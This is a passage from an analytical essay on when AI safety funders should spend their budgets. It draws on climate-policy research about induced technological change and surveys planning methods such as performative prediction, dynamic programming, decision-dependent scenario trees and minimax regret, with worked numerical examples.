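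*Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (Goulder and Mathai, 1998) compares the best climate policy when technological progress responds to policy with the best policy when it does not. If the progress comes from R&D, the world should move some emission cuts from the present to the future, when they will be cheaper. If it comes from learning by doing, the best timing could shift earlier or later, because early cuts bring down later costs. In the simulations, the effect on timing was very weak in both cases. The effect on costs was often large when governments had to meet a fixed target, and usually much smaller when they could weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the benefits.

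Popp estimated that the best carbon tax would make the world better off by $1.74 trillion if energy R&D stayed at the level it would have without any climate policy, and by $1.88 trillion if R&D could respond to the tax. He describes the difference as an 8.3% overstatement of the policy's cost when the response is ignored. The published version, Popp (2004), gives 9.4%. Errors in this direction are a common finding. A Pew report also concludes that models without policy-induced progress tend to overestimate what climate policy costs.

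The 8.3% reflects an underestimate of the carbon tax's benefit, not a loss from setting the wrong tax. A government that wrongly took innovation as given would still have set nearly the right tax, because the best tax was virtually the same in both cases. After a century, the temperature differed by only 0.04%. When Popp held emissions at the same level in both cases, 8.1 of the 8.3 points remained, so nearly all of the gain came from cheaper emissions cuts rather than a better climate.

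Popp's estimate also depends on what the extra researchers would otherwise have done. He assumed that half of any new energy R&D displaces other R&D, which is worth four times as much to society as ordinary investment. Without this displacement, his 8.3% estimate rises to 9.5%. Under a stricter policy that holds emissions at their 1995 level, induced innovation adds 5.6% with displacement and 8.3% without it. In *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy*, Popp argues that learning-by-doing models that ignore this displacement are too optimistic about technology. A safety funder makes the same error if it hires people away from other useful safety projects and counts everything they produce as a gain.

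### Comparing equal amounts of progress

Goulder and Mathai's comparison has a weakness that also affects Popp's. The economists Pade and Greaker, as reported by Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007) in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy; Interaction Between Environmental Taxes and Innovation Externalities*, object that the case with induced progress has more progress than the case without it. Most of the difference between the two cases would therefore appear whatever the source of the extra progress.

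A fair test of the assumption compares two cases with the same research progress. In *Optimal CO2 abatement and technological change*, Greaker and Pade (2008) found the best carbon tax when private companies do research in response to it, then found the best tax again with the same path of innovation treated as if it would happen anyway. In their simulations, the tax should sometimes start higher when research responds to it. This happened when new ideas made later ideas easier to find, or when weak patents let competitors copy an invention. In both situations, research benefits people who don't pay for it, so companies do too little unless the government gives them an extra incentive.

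Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025) make the most thorough comparison, in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*. They took 739 scenarios from 13 leading families of climate models and fitted the falling cost of emission cuts in two ways. The cost drops by about 3% a year at first if time drives the fall, or by 14% each time total past emission cuts double if those cuts drive it. They then calculated the best policy for each version.

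| | No progress | Progress driven by time | Progress driven by past cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last tonne cut, 2020 | $191 | $140 | $213 |
| Cost of the last tonne cut, 2050 | $421 | $285 | $346 |
| Emissions in 2030 (billion tonnes) | 39.1 | 40.9 | 30.5 |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 35.3 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.0°C | 2.5°C | 2.4°C |

If the cost of cutting emissions falls with time, the world should delay cuts, and emissions in 2030 are slightly higher than with no progress at all. If past cuts bring the cost down, emissions in 2030 should be a quarter lower, and it is worth paying 50% more at the start for the last tonne cut. The two plans still lead to almost the same warming in 2100, so the schedule changes much more than the outcome, as in the two-period example. However, warming is only part of what these models minimise.

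The two columns still differ in how fast costs fall. To remove that difference, Coppens and colleagues built an exogenous replica of the endogenous model, with the same cost at every date, and found the best policy again. Any remaining gap comes from the incentive to act early to learn. Counting that incentive raises the price worth paying at the start by 41%, lowers emissions in 2050 by 10%, and reduces warming in 2100 by 0.13°C. They call these figures an upper bound on the error because real progress probably depends on both time and past action.

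They could not estimate how much depends on time and how much on total past cuts. The two rise together in the data, as safety spending and safety research do, so the scenarios fit either explanation. Most modellers choose time. Coppens and colleagues classify 13 of 22 current families of policy models as exogenous and four as fully endogenous. In the other five, costs fall as people use a technology, but the planner ignores this when deciding how much to use early. These five families have the same flaw as the funder who correctly expects an A of 1.52 but still spends only 27%.

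The results of an endogenous model also depend on whether it assumes that new ideas get harder or easier to find as knowledge grows. Most learning-by-doing models assume that they get harder to find, while many R&D models assume that they get easier. In one well-known model that assumes they get easier, carbon taxes could be very low because a temporary subsidy for clean research was so effective.

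### Research now and emission cuts later

R&D models put research first and delay only the use of a technology, so Goulder and Mathai's advice to postpone some emission cuts doesn't support saving. In these models, a government pays for research while clean energy is expensive, then installs clean energy on a large scale once the research has made it cheap. Learning-by-doing models have no separate research to pay for, so the only way to make clean energy cheap is to start using it.

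Gerlagh and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to the policies that the models allow. In their R&D model, a patent lasts for one period, so companies invent only what they can sell before it expires. If the government can subsidise research directly, it does so early and leaves more of the emission cuts for later. If it has only a carbon tax, the tax has to make research profitable by creating enough demand for the technology, so the technology is used early. They prove that, with only a carbon tax, the best taxes and emission cuts in the R&D model are exactly the same as in a matching learning-by-doing model. In their simulation, the carbon tax starts at about twice the damage that emissions do, and the ratio falls as the industry matures.

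A safety funder's plan may likewise depend on whether it can pay for productivity separately from research results. In the two-period example, the same spending produces both early results and higher productivity later. A funder that can buy productivity directly, for instance by training researchers or building shared software, can do that first and postpone projects that would be cheaper later.

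Coppens and colleagues show that the best carbon taxes, emissions and temperatures can be the same in an R&D model as in an exogenous one. This happens if costs follow the same path in both models and R&D spending is small compared with the whole economy. The results match only at the best policy. If a government cuts its research budget, costs fall more slowly in the R&D model but fall as before in the exogenous one. The exogenous model therefore can't be used to work out how much research the government should pay for.

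The speed at which an economy can change may matter more for timing than the source of progress does. Schwoon and Tol, in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, extended Goulder and Mathai's model, in which knowledge, H, grows in two ways:

dH/dt = α · H + k · Ψ(I, H).

The first term is progress that happens anyway, and the second is progress from research investment, I. Setting k to zero makes the model exogenous. Schwoon and Tol added a penalty that rises with the square of each change in emission cuts, because replacing power stations and buildings early is expensive. With the penalty, the best plan starts cutting much earlier, whatever drives progress. Learning by doing then adds little to early cuts and may even reduce them. Induced progress still makes the target considerably cheaper to reach.

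The penalty has the same form as the adjustment costs in medical research, where a rapid increase in funding was followed by waste. If safety organisations are as hard to expand as medical research, leaving out adjustment costs could distort a funder's spending schedule more than assuming the wrong source of progress would.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

Research is a safety funder's main activity and takes most of its budget, whereas in climate models it is a small expense that makes the main activity, cutting emissions, cheaper. The condition under which an exogenous model gives the right advice therefore doesn't hold for a safety funder. Also, if the funder waits, others may not do the early research.

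Climate models also cover much longer periods. In Popp's model, the total benefit of the carbon tax is at first smaller when research responds to the tax than when it doesn't, because the research has to be paid for. It becomes larger only around 2125, more than a century after the tax begins. A safety funder who expects very capable AI within a few years has far less time to benefit from better tools and knowledge.

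A deadline can therefore make the choice of assumption less important. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives between the two periods of the example and makes later research useless. The best first-period share is then 60% if A is fixed and 64% if A = 1 + √x, and planning with the wrong assumption reduces expected output by at most 0.2%. But the loss is this small only if the funder plans for the deadline. If A = 1 + √x and the funder overlooks it, the 48% plan loses 2% and the 27% plan loses 12%.

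Small shortfalls in research may also have large consequences. Damage from warming rises gradually in these climate models, but a safety method might work only once researchers have solved all of its main problems. In the original example, with A = 1 + √x and no deadline, the 48% plan reaches 2.03 units of research and the 27% plan reaches 1.94. If safety required 2.0 units, only the 48% plan would succeed. If it required 1.8 or 2.2 units, the choice of plan would make no difference.

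In Gan's scenario, which includes a catastrophe, late safety research can't lower the danger that has already passed, even though some learning needs no dedicated computing power. At the baseline budget, moving computing power from customers to early safety research leaves the risk within one percentage point of the risk under the best tested plan that can also slow capability research.

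## Methods for solving the plan and the forecast together

In the two-period example, a funder who takes later productivity as given spends 27% of the budget early. If early research raises that productivity, spending 48% early would be better. Updating the forecast every time the plan changes doesn't lead to 48%.

### Alternating between forecast and plan

The simplest method is to forecast research progress, choose the best plan for that forecast, forecast again under the new plan, and repeat until neither changes. The forecaster and the planner can work in different organisations, since each needs only the other's latest numbers.

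In the example, the best first-period share for a given forecast of later productivity, A, is x = 1/(1 + 1.2 · A²), and the correct forecast for a given share is A = 1 + √x. If the first forecast is 1.5, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Forecast of A | Best first-period share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 27.0% |
| 2 | 1.520 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 1.515 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 1.516 | 26.6% |

A funder who starts from a forecast of 1 plans to spend 45%, then 23%, then 28%, and ends at the same 26.6%. That final plan is the best one for its forecast and makes the forecast correct, but output is 4.5% below its maximum, compared with 4.3% below before any updating. In each round, the funder corrects the value of A but treats it as fixed when choosing x, so the plan never accounts for the effect of early spending on A.

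Computer scientists study this loop as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated updating converges to a single stable point if the problem is smooth enough and

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly decisions shift the outcomes, γ how sharply losses rise around the best choice, and β how strongly the slope of the losses responds to a change in the decision or the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. Even when they all hold, exact agreement takes infinitely many rounds, so in practice people stop once the changes are small.

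Sometimes the rounds of planning and forecasting never settle. Suppose a training programme raises later productivity from 1 to 2, but only if the funder spends at least 40% of the budget early. With a forecast of 1, the best plan is to spend 45% early. That pays for the programme, so the next forecast is 2, and the best plan for that forecast is to spend 17% early. The programme then has too little money, so the forecast returns to 1 and the funder goes back to 45%. The best choice is 40%, just enough for the programme, but the funder never tries it. *Performative Prediction* has a similar toy case, where updating alternates between 1 and 0 forever and the best choice is 1/2.

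*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even when the rounds settle, they can settle on the worst available plan. The same can happen to a funder. Suppose a new research field becomes more useful as it grows. If the funder supports it at level θ, between 0 and 1, each unit of support is worth 0.8 · θ, and the total cost is θ²/2. The funder starts with full support, so the forecaster reports a value of 0.8 per unit. Treating that value as fixed, the funder cuts support to 0.8, which would then be the best level. The value falls to 0.64, the funder cuts again, and support shrinks toward zero. The net benefit, which was 0.3 at full support, shrinks to zero with it. In the paper's example, updating leads to the worst plan whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which it reliably converges.

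It is better to ask the forecaster for a curve than for a single number. In the two-period example, the forecaster would report that A is about 1.45 if the funder spends 20% early, 1.63 at 40% and 1.77 at 60%. A planner can use those three numbers to find a share close to 48% without further rounds. But producing the curve requires an estimate of how research responds to spending, and the evidence on that is weak.

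### Making research part of the problem

Optimal control and dynamic programming build the curve into the problem. The research stock becomes a state variable, a quantity that the planner carries from one period to the next, as it does with money. In the two-period example, the early research stock is R = √x, and the funder maximises

R + (1 + R) · √(1.2 · (1 − x)).

The shadow value of R is the rise in total output from one more unit of it:

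1 + √(1.2 · (1 − x)).

The 1 is the value of the early research itself, and the square root is the value of its effect on later work. At the 48% plan, the shadow value is 1.79. A funder who alternates between forecasting and planning uses a value of 1 in every round, which leaves out 44% of what early research is worth.

Optimal control follows a single path through time. Cook and Corlouer knew the starting values of their funder's stocks and the conditions for the end, so they used a computer to adjust an initial guess of the whole path until it satisfied the equations at every date and the conditions at both ends.

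Once the planner has the shadow values, the choice at each date can be simple. In Gan's model, if all three uses of computing power have square-root returns, each gets a share proportional to the square of a coefficient that combines its shadow value with its technology. For example, if the coefficients for capability research, safety research and customers are in the ratio 2:1:1, the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. But the coefficients depend on what happens later, so the planner must still solve for the whole path.

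Dynamic programming works backwards. The planner takes the last period first, finds the best spending for every possible combination of money and research, and records the result. For the period before, the planner chooses the spending that gives the most now plus the recorded value of the combination it leads to. Written as an equation, the value V of a situation in period t is

V(t) = max [result now + average of V(t + 1)].

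In the two-period example, a funder who enters the second period with money M and research R spends everything, so the recorded value is (1 + R) · √M.

The advantage is that the planner gets a feedback rule, which sets spending according to what has happened so far. If a funder's investments lose half their value, the funder can look up the best spending for the new situation instead of solving the problem again, as a fixed schedule would require.

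The drawback is the amount of computation required. If money, research and influence each have 100 possible levels, there are a million combinations, and a fourth stock raises that to 100 million. Adjustment costs would require a fourth stock, because the planner has to keep track of last year's spending. Cook and Corlouer considered letting returns depend on last year's spending, but expected this to make their model harder to use and possibly harder to solve.

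Optimal control avoids the grid but can stop at a schedule that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. Gan deals with this by searching simple rules from several starting points. At least six of eight searches reached the same answer for the two-stage rules, and at least two of three did for the twelve-stage rules. Allowing 24 stages instead of 12 changed the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.06 percentage points. A finer schedule would therefore add little, but a very different schedule could still be better.

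### Trees that branch only if the funder pays

A schedule fixed at the start also leaves out what the funder learns about which research works. Planners often represent learning with a scenario tree, which branches wherever the planner learns which of several possibilities is true. An ordinary tree has the same branches at the same dates whatever the planner does, so all learning in it is exogenous.

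Suppose a funder has $10 million and two years. An established approach produces one unit of research per $1 million. A new approach has a 40% chance of working, and would produce two units per $1 million if it works and nothing otherwise. A $2 million pilot in the first year would reveal whether it works, and the funder spends the rest in the second year. For simplicity, savings earn nothing and returns don't diminish.

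| Plan | New approach works (40%) | New approach fails (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pilot, then fund the better approach | 16 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Skip the pilot, fund the established approach | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skip the pilot, fund the new approach | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Skip the pilot and learn the answer anyway | 20 | 10 | 14 |

The pilot is the best plan the funder can carry out, and it would be worth up to about $2.9 million. A planner using an ordinary decision tree would put the branch in the second year whether or not anyone ran a pilot, and so would skip the pilot, expecting 14 units but getting 10.

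If somebody else publishes the answer in time with probability q, skipping the pilot and waiting gives 10 + 4q units on average, which is better than running the pilot only if q is above 30%. For each project, the dispute about whether funders learn by waiting or by spending is therefore a dispute about the size of q.

To make the tree depend on the plan, the programmer needs a rule for futures that the planner can't yet tell apart. In an ordinary tree, the plan must make the same decisions in two such futures up to the date when they separate. Goel and Grossmann (2005), in *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs*, let that date depend on the decisions. They had developed the idea for gas fields, where a company discovers a field's properties only by installing a platform there. Until it does, its decisions have to be the same whether the field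 is good or bad.

They tested their method on a factory that makes a product in several sizes and learns what each size costs to make only by making it. With five sizes, five periods and 16 possible futures, the problem had about 14,000 constraints and took eight minutes to solve on a desktop computer of the time. With seven sizes, seven periods and 64 futures, it had about 182,000 constraints and took almost four hours to solve to provably within 0.04% of the best solution. Running a standard method for ten times as long gave an answer that was provably within only 0.24% of the best.

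A research portfolio can quickly become larger than that. Ten projects that each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible outcomes, which form 523,776 pairs. Goel and Grossmann showed that the rule needs to cover only pairs that differ in a single project, which leaves 5,120 pairs. Even so, *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) reports that Solak and colleagues, who modelled a portfolio of research projects in 2010, acknowledged that decision-dependent uncertainty made the problem much harder to solve.

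Spending can also change the odds of success. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) distinguishes decisions that do this from those that affect only when the planner learns something. For example, the funder in the table might spend another $1 million training researchers before the pilot, which would make the new approach more likely to work. The remaining $7 million would produce 14 units if it works and 7 if it doesn't, so the training is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from 40% to more than 60%.

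An ordinary tree can't include this choice, because its probabilities can't depend on decisions. The funder could draw one tree with the training and one without, but would need a separate tree for every possible amount. Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) offer a faster method for problems with two stages, though a funder who revises grants every year has more than two. The method chooses today's decision using a rough estimate of later costs, solves the later stage, and uses the result to improve the estimate. They found it extremely effective on large production-planning problems.

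### Simulating forward

Approximate dynamic programming can handle many stages and changing odds together. Webster, Santen and Parpas (2011), in *An approximate dynamic programming framework for modeling global climate policy*, used it to decide how far to cut emissions when the future cost of cutting them is uncertain. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate many futures with varied emission cuts and random costs, and record how well each one turns out from every stage onwards.
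2. Fit a formula that estimates the value of a situation from a few of its features. They used the economy's capital stock and the global temperature.
3. Simulate new futures, and at each stage choose the cut that the formula rates best.
4. Correct the formula where its estimates were wrong, and go back to step 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Because the simulation runs forward in time, the programmer can let each random draw depend on the previous decision. In one such model, a 10% cut in emissions in one stage lowers the expected cost of cuts in the next stage by 2%.

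The climate model has seven state variables. Even with only six levels for each, there are 279,936 combinations, and ordinary dynamic programming could solve no more than three decision stages in a reasonable time. The approximate method solved seven stages. When the researchers removed the uncertainty to allow comparison with an exact solution, the method's answers were within 5% of that solution.

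Uncertainty about costs slightly lowered the best early cuts. When early cuts also reduced later costs, the best cuts rose in every stage. Webster and colleagues did not find this surprising, since costs in that version are lower on average. The two versions therefore contain different amounts of progress, which is the weakness Pade and Greaker found in earlier climate studies.

The results also show how much a feedback rule can matter, because no fixed schedule could be right for first-stage cost shocks in both directions. In the version without the link to later costs, the best second-stage cut is usually between 7% and 9% after a shock in one direction and between 2% and 4% after an equally large shock in the other.

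A safety funder could use the same four steps, with money, the research stock and the number of years without AGI as the features. Each simulated grant would change the odds of later results.

The method's worst failure is hard to detect. If the formula in step 2 has the wrong shape, the estimates settle on a wrong answer, as can also happen when alternating between forecast and plan. Webster and colleagues checked for this with a second version that fits many small formulas, each for a limited range of situations. They expect that version to do better where values change abruptly. An S-shaped success curve could cause this problem for a safety funder.

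### Plans that do tolerably under every assumption

All these methods require an equation for how spending affects research, and a funder may not know which equation is right. The funder can avoid choosing one by using minimax regret, as Gan's regulator does, and picking the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. In the two-period example, a plan's regret is the research output it loses compared with the best plan under the true assumption.

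| First-period share | Regret if A is fixed at 1.5 | Regret if A = 1 + √x | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 39% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 48% | 0.046 | 0 | 0.046 |

The 48% plan's largest regret is about half that of the 27% plan. A share of 39% is better than either and loses at most 0.8% of output whichever assumption is true. It is also close to the 41% a funder would spend if they gave the two assumptions equal odds.

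The result depends on which assumptions the funder includes. If the funder adds a stronger link, A = 0.5 + 2 · √x, the best compromise rises from 39% to about 45%, no matter how unlikely that link is. Someone who wants to justify early spending can therefore do so by adding an extreme assumption.

The choice of plan also depends on how regret is measured. Gan measured it in the probability of catastrophe, which shrinks differences near 100%. Reductions from 99.9% to 99% and from 50% to 49.1% both count as 0.9 percentage points, but the first removes a third of the total hazard and the second removes less than 3%. A regulator who measured regret in hazard might choose a different plan.

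A funder willing to assign probabilities to the assumptions can instead test each candidate rule on many random draws of the inputs and pick the one with the best average result, as Cook did with constant spending rates. His draws included investment returns that made the funder's capital shrink, but he fixed the split between research and influence at half the money each.

The number of draws matters when two spending rules perform almost equally well. Suppose that spending 6% a year improves the objective by 0.002 on average compared with spending 4%, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws. After 100 draws, the standard error is 0.005, which is too large to tell which rule is better. After 2,500 draws, it is 0.001, which is just about small enough.

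Minimax regret and simulation can both find a reasonable plan for a funder who must commit now. As Gan and Cook used them, neither method lets the funder change course after learning something new. A funder who can revise the plan every year should combine them with a feedback rule, or at least rerun them each year with new evidence.

### When a simple forecast is good enough

Many funders do not need these methods. Whether a funder can use a plain forecast of research progress depends first on how much its own decisions could change the forecast. The table shows how much the field's yearly output would fall if the funder stopped giving and nobody replaced the money.

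| Funder's share of spending | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 34.0% |

A forecast of safety research could easily be wrong by 10% for other reasons. By that standard, a funder with a tenth of the field can use the simple forecast at any exponent in Cook's interval. A funder with half the field can use it only if the exponent is below about 0.15. Coefficient Giving, with more than half the philanthropic money, would therefore need good evidence of a very low exponent before it took progress as given.

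A small donor still has to count the effect of its grants on later research. If everyone else follows the 27% plan and A = 1 + √x, an extra dollar from a small donor adds almost twice as much research if spent early as if spent late, because early spending also makes everyone's later work more productive. That ratio doesn't depend on the donor's size. The donor can take the value of A from somebody else's forecast, but should use the shadow value of early research to decide when to give.

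Time matters because early research has to make later work more productive before very capable AI arrives. The next table shows how much, in the two-period example, a funder loses by treating A as fixed when it depends on early spending. The funder knows the chance that AGI will arrive between the periods and plans for it.

| Chance that AGI arrives before the second period | Loss from taking A as fixed |
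|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 35% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the cumulative chance reaches 35% after about four years. A funder could then ignore any effect on later productivity that takes longer than four years to appear, and lose about 1% or less by doing so. If the median arrival is two years away, the cutoff falls to about 15 months. Training a new researcher might take that long, but shared software for running experiments could help other teams within weeks, so a large funder should still count its effect on their work.

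A funder's share of the field can also change, partly because of its own grants. If early grants attract researchers whom universities and companies then pay, outside research grows and the timing of the funder's spending matters less. Cook and Corlouer suggest that the challenge for funders may be to push the world towards having enough outside safety research that their own timing no longer matters.
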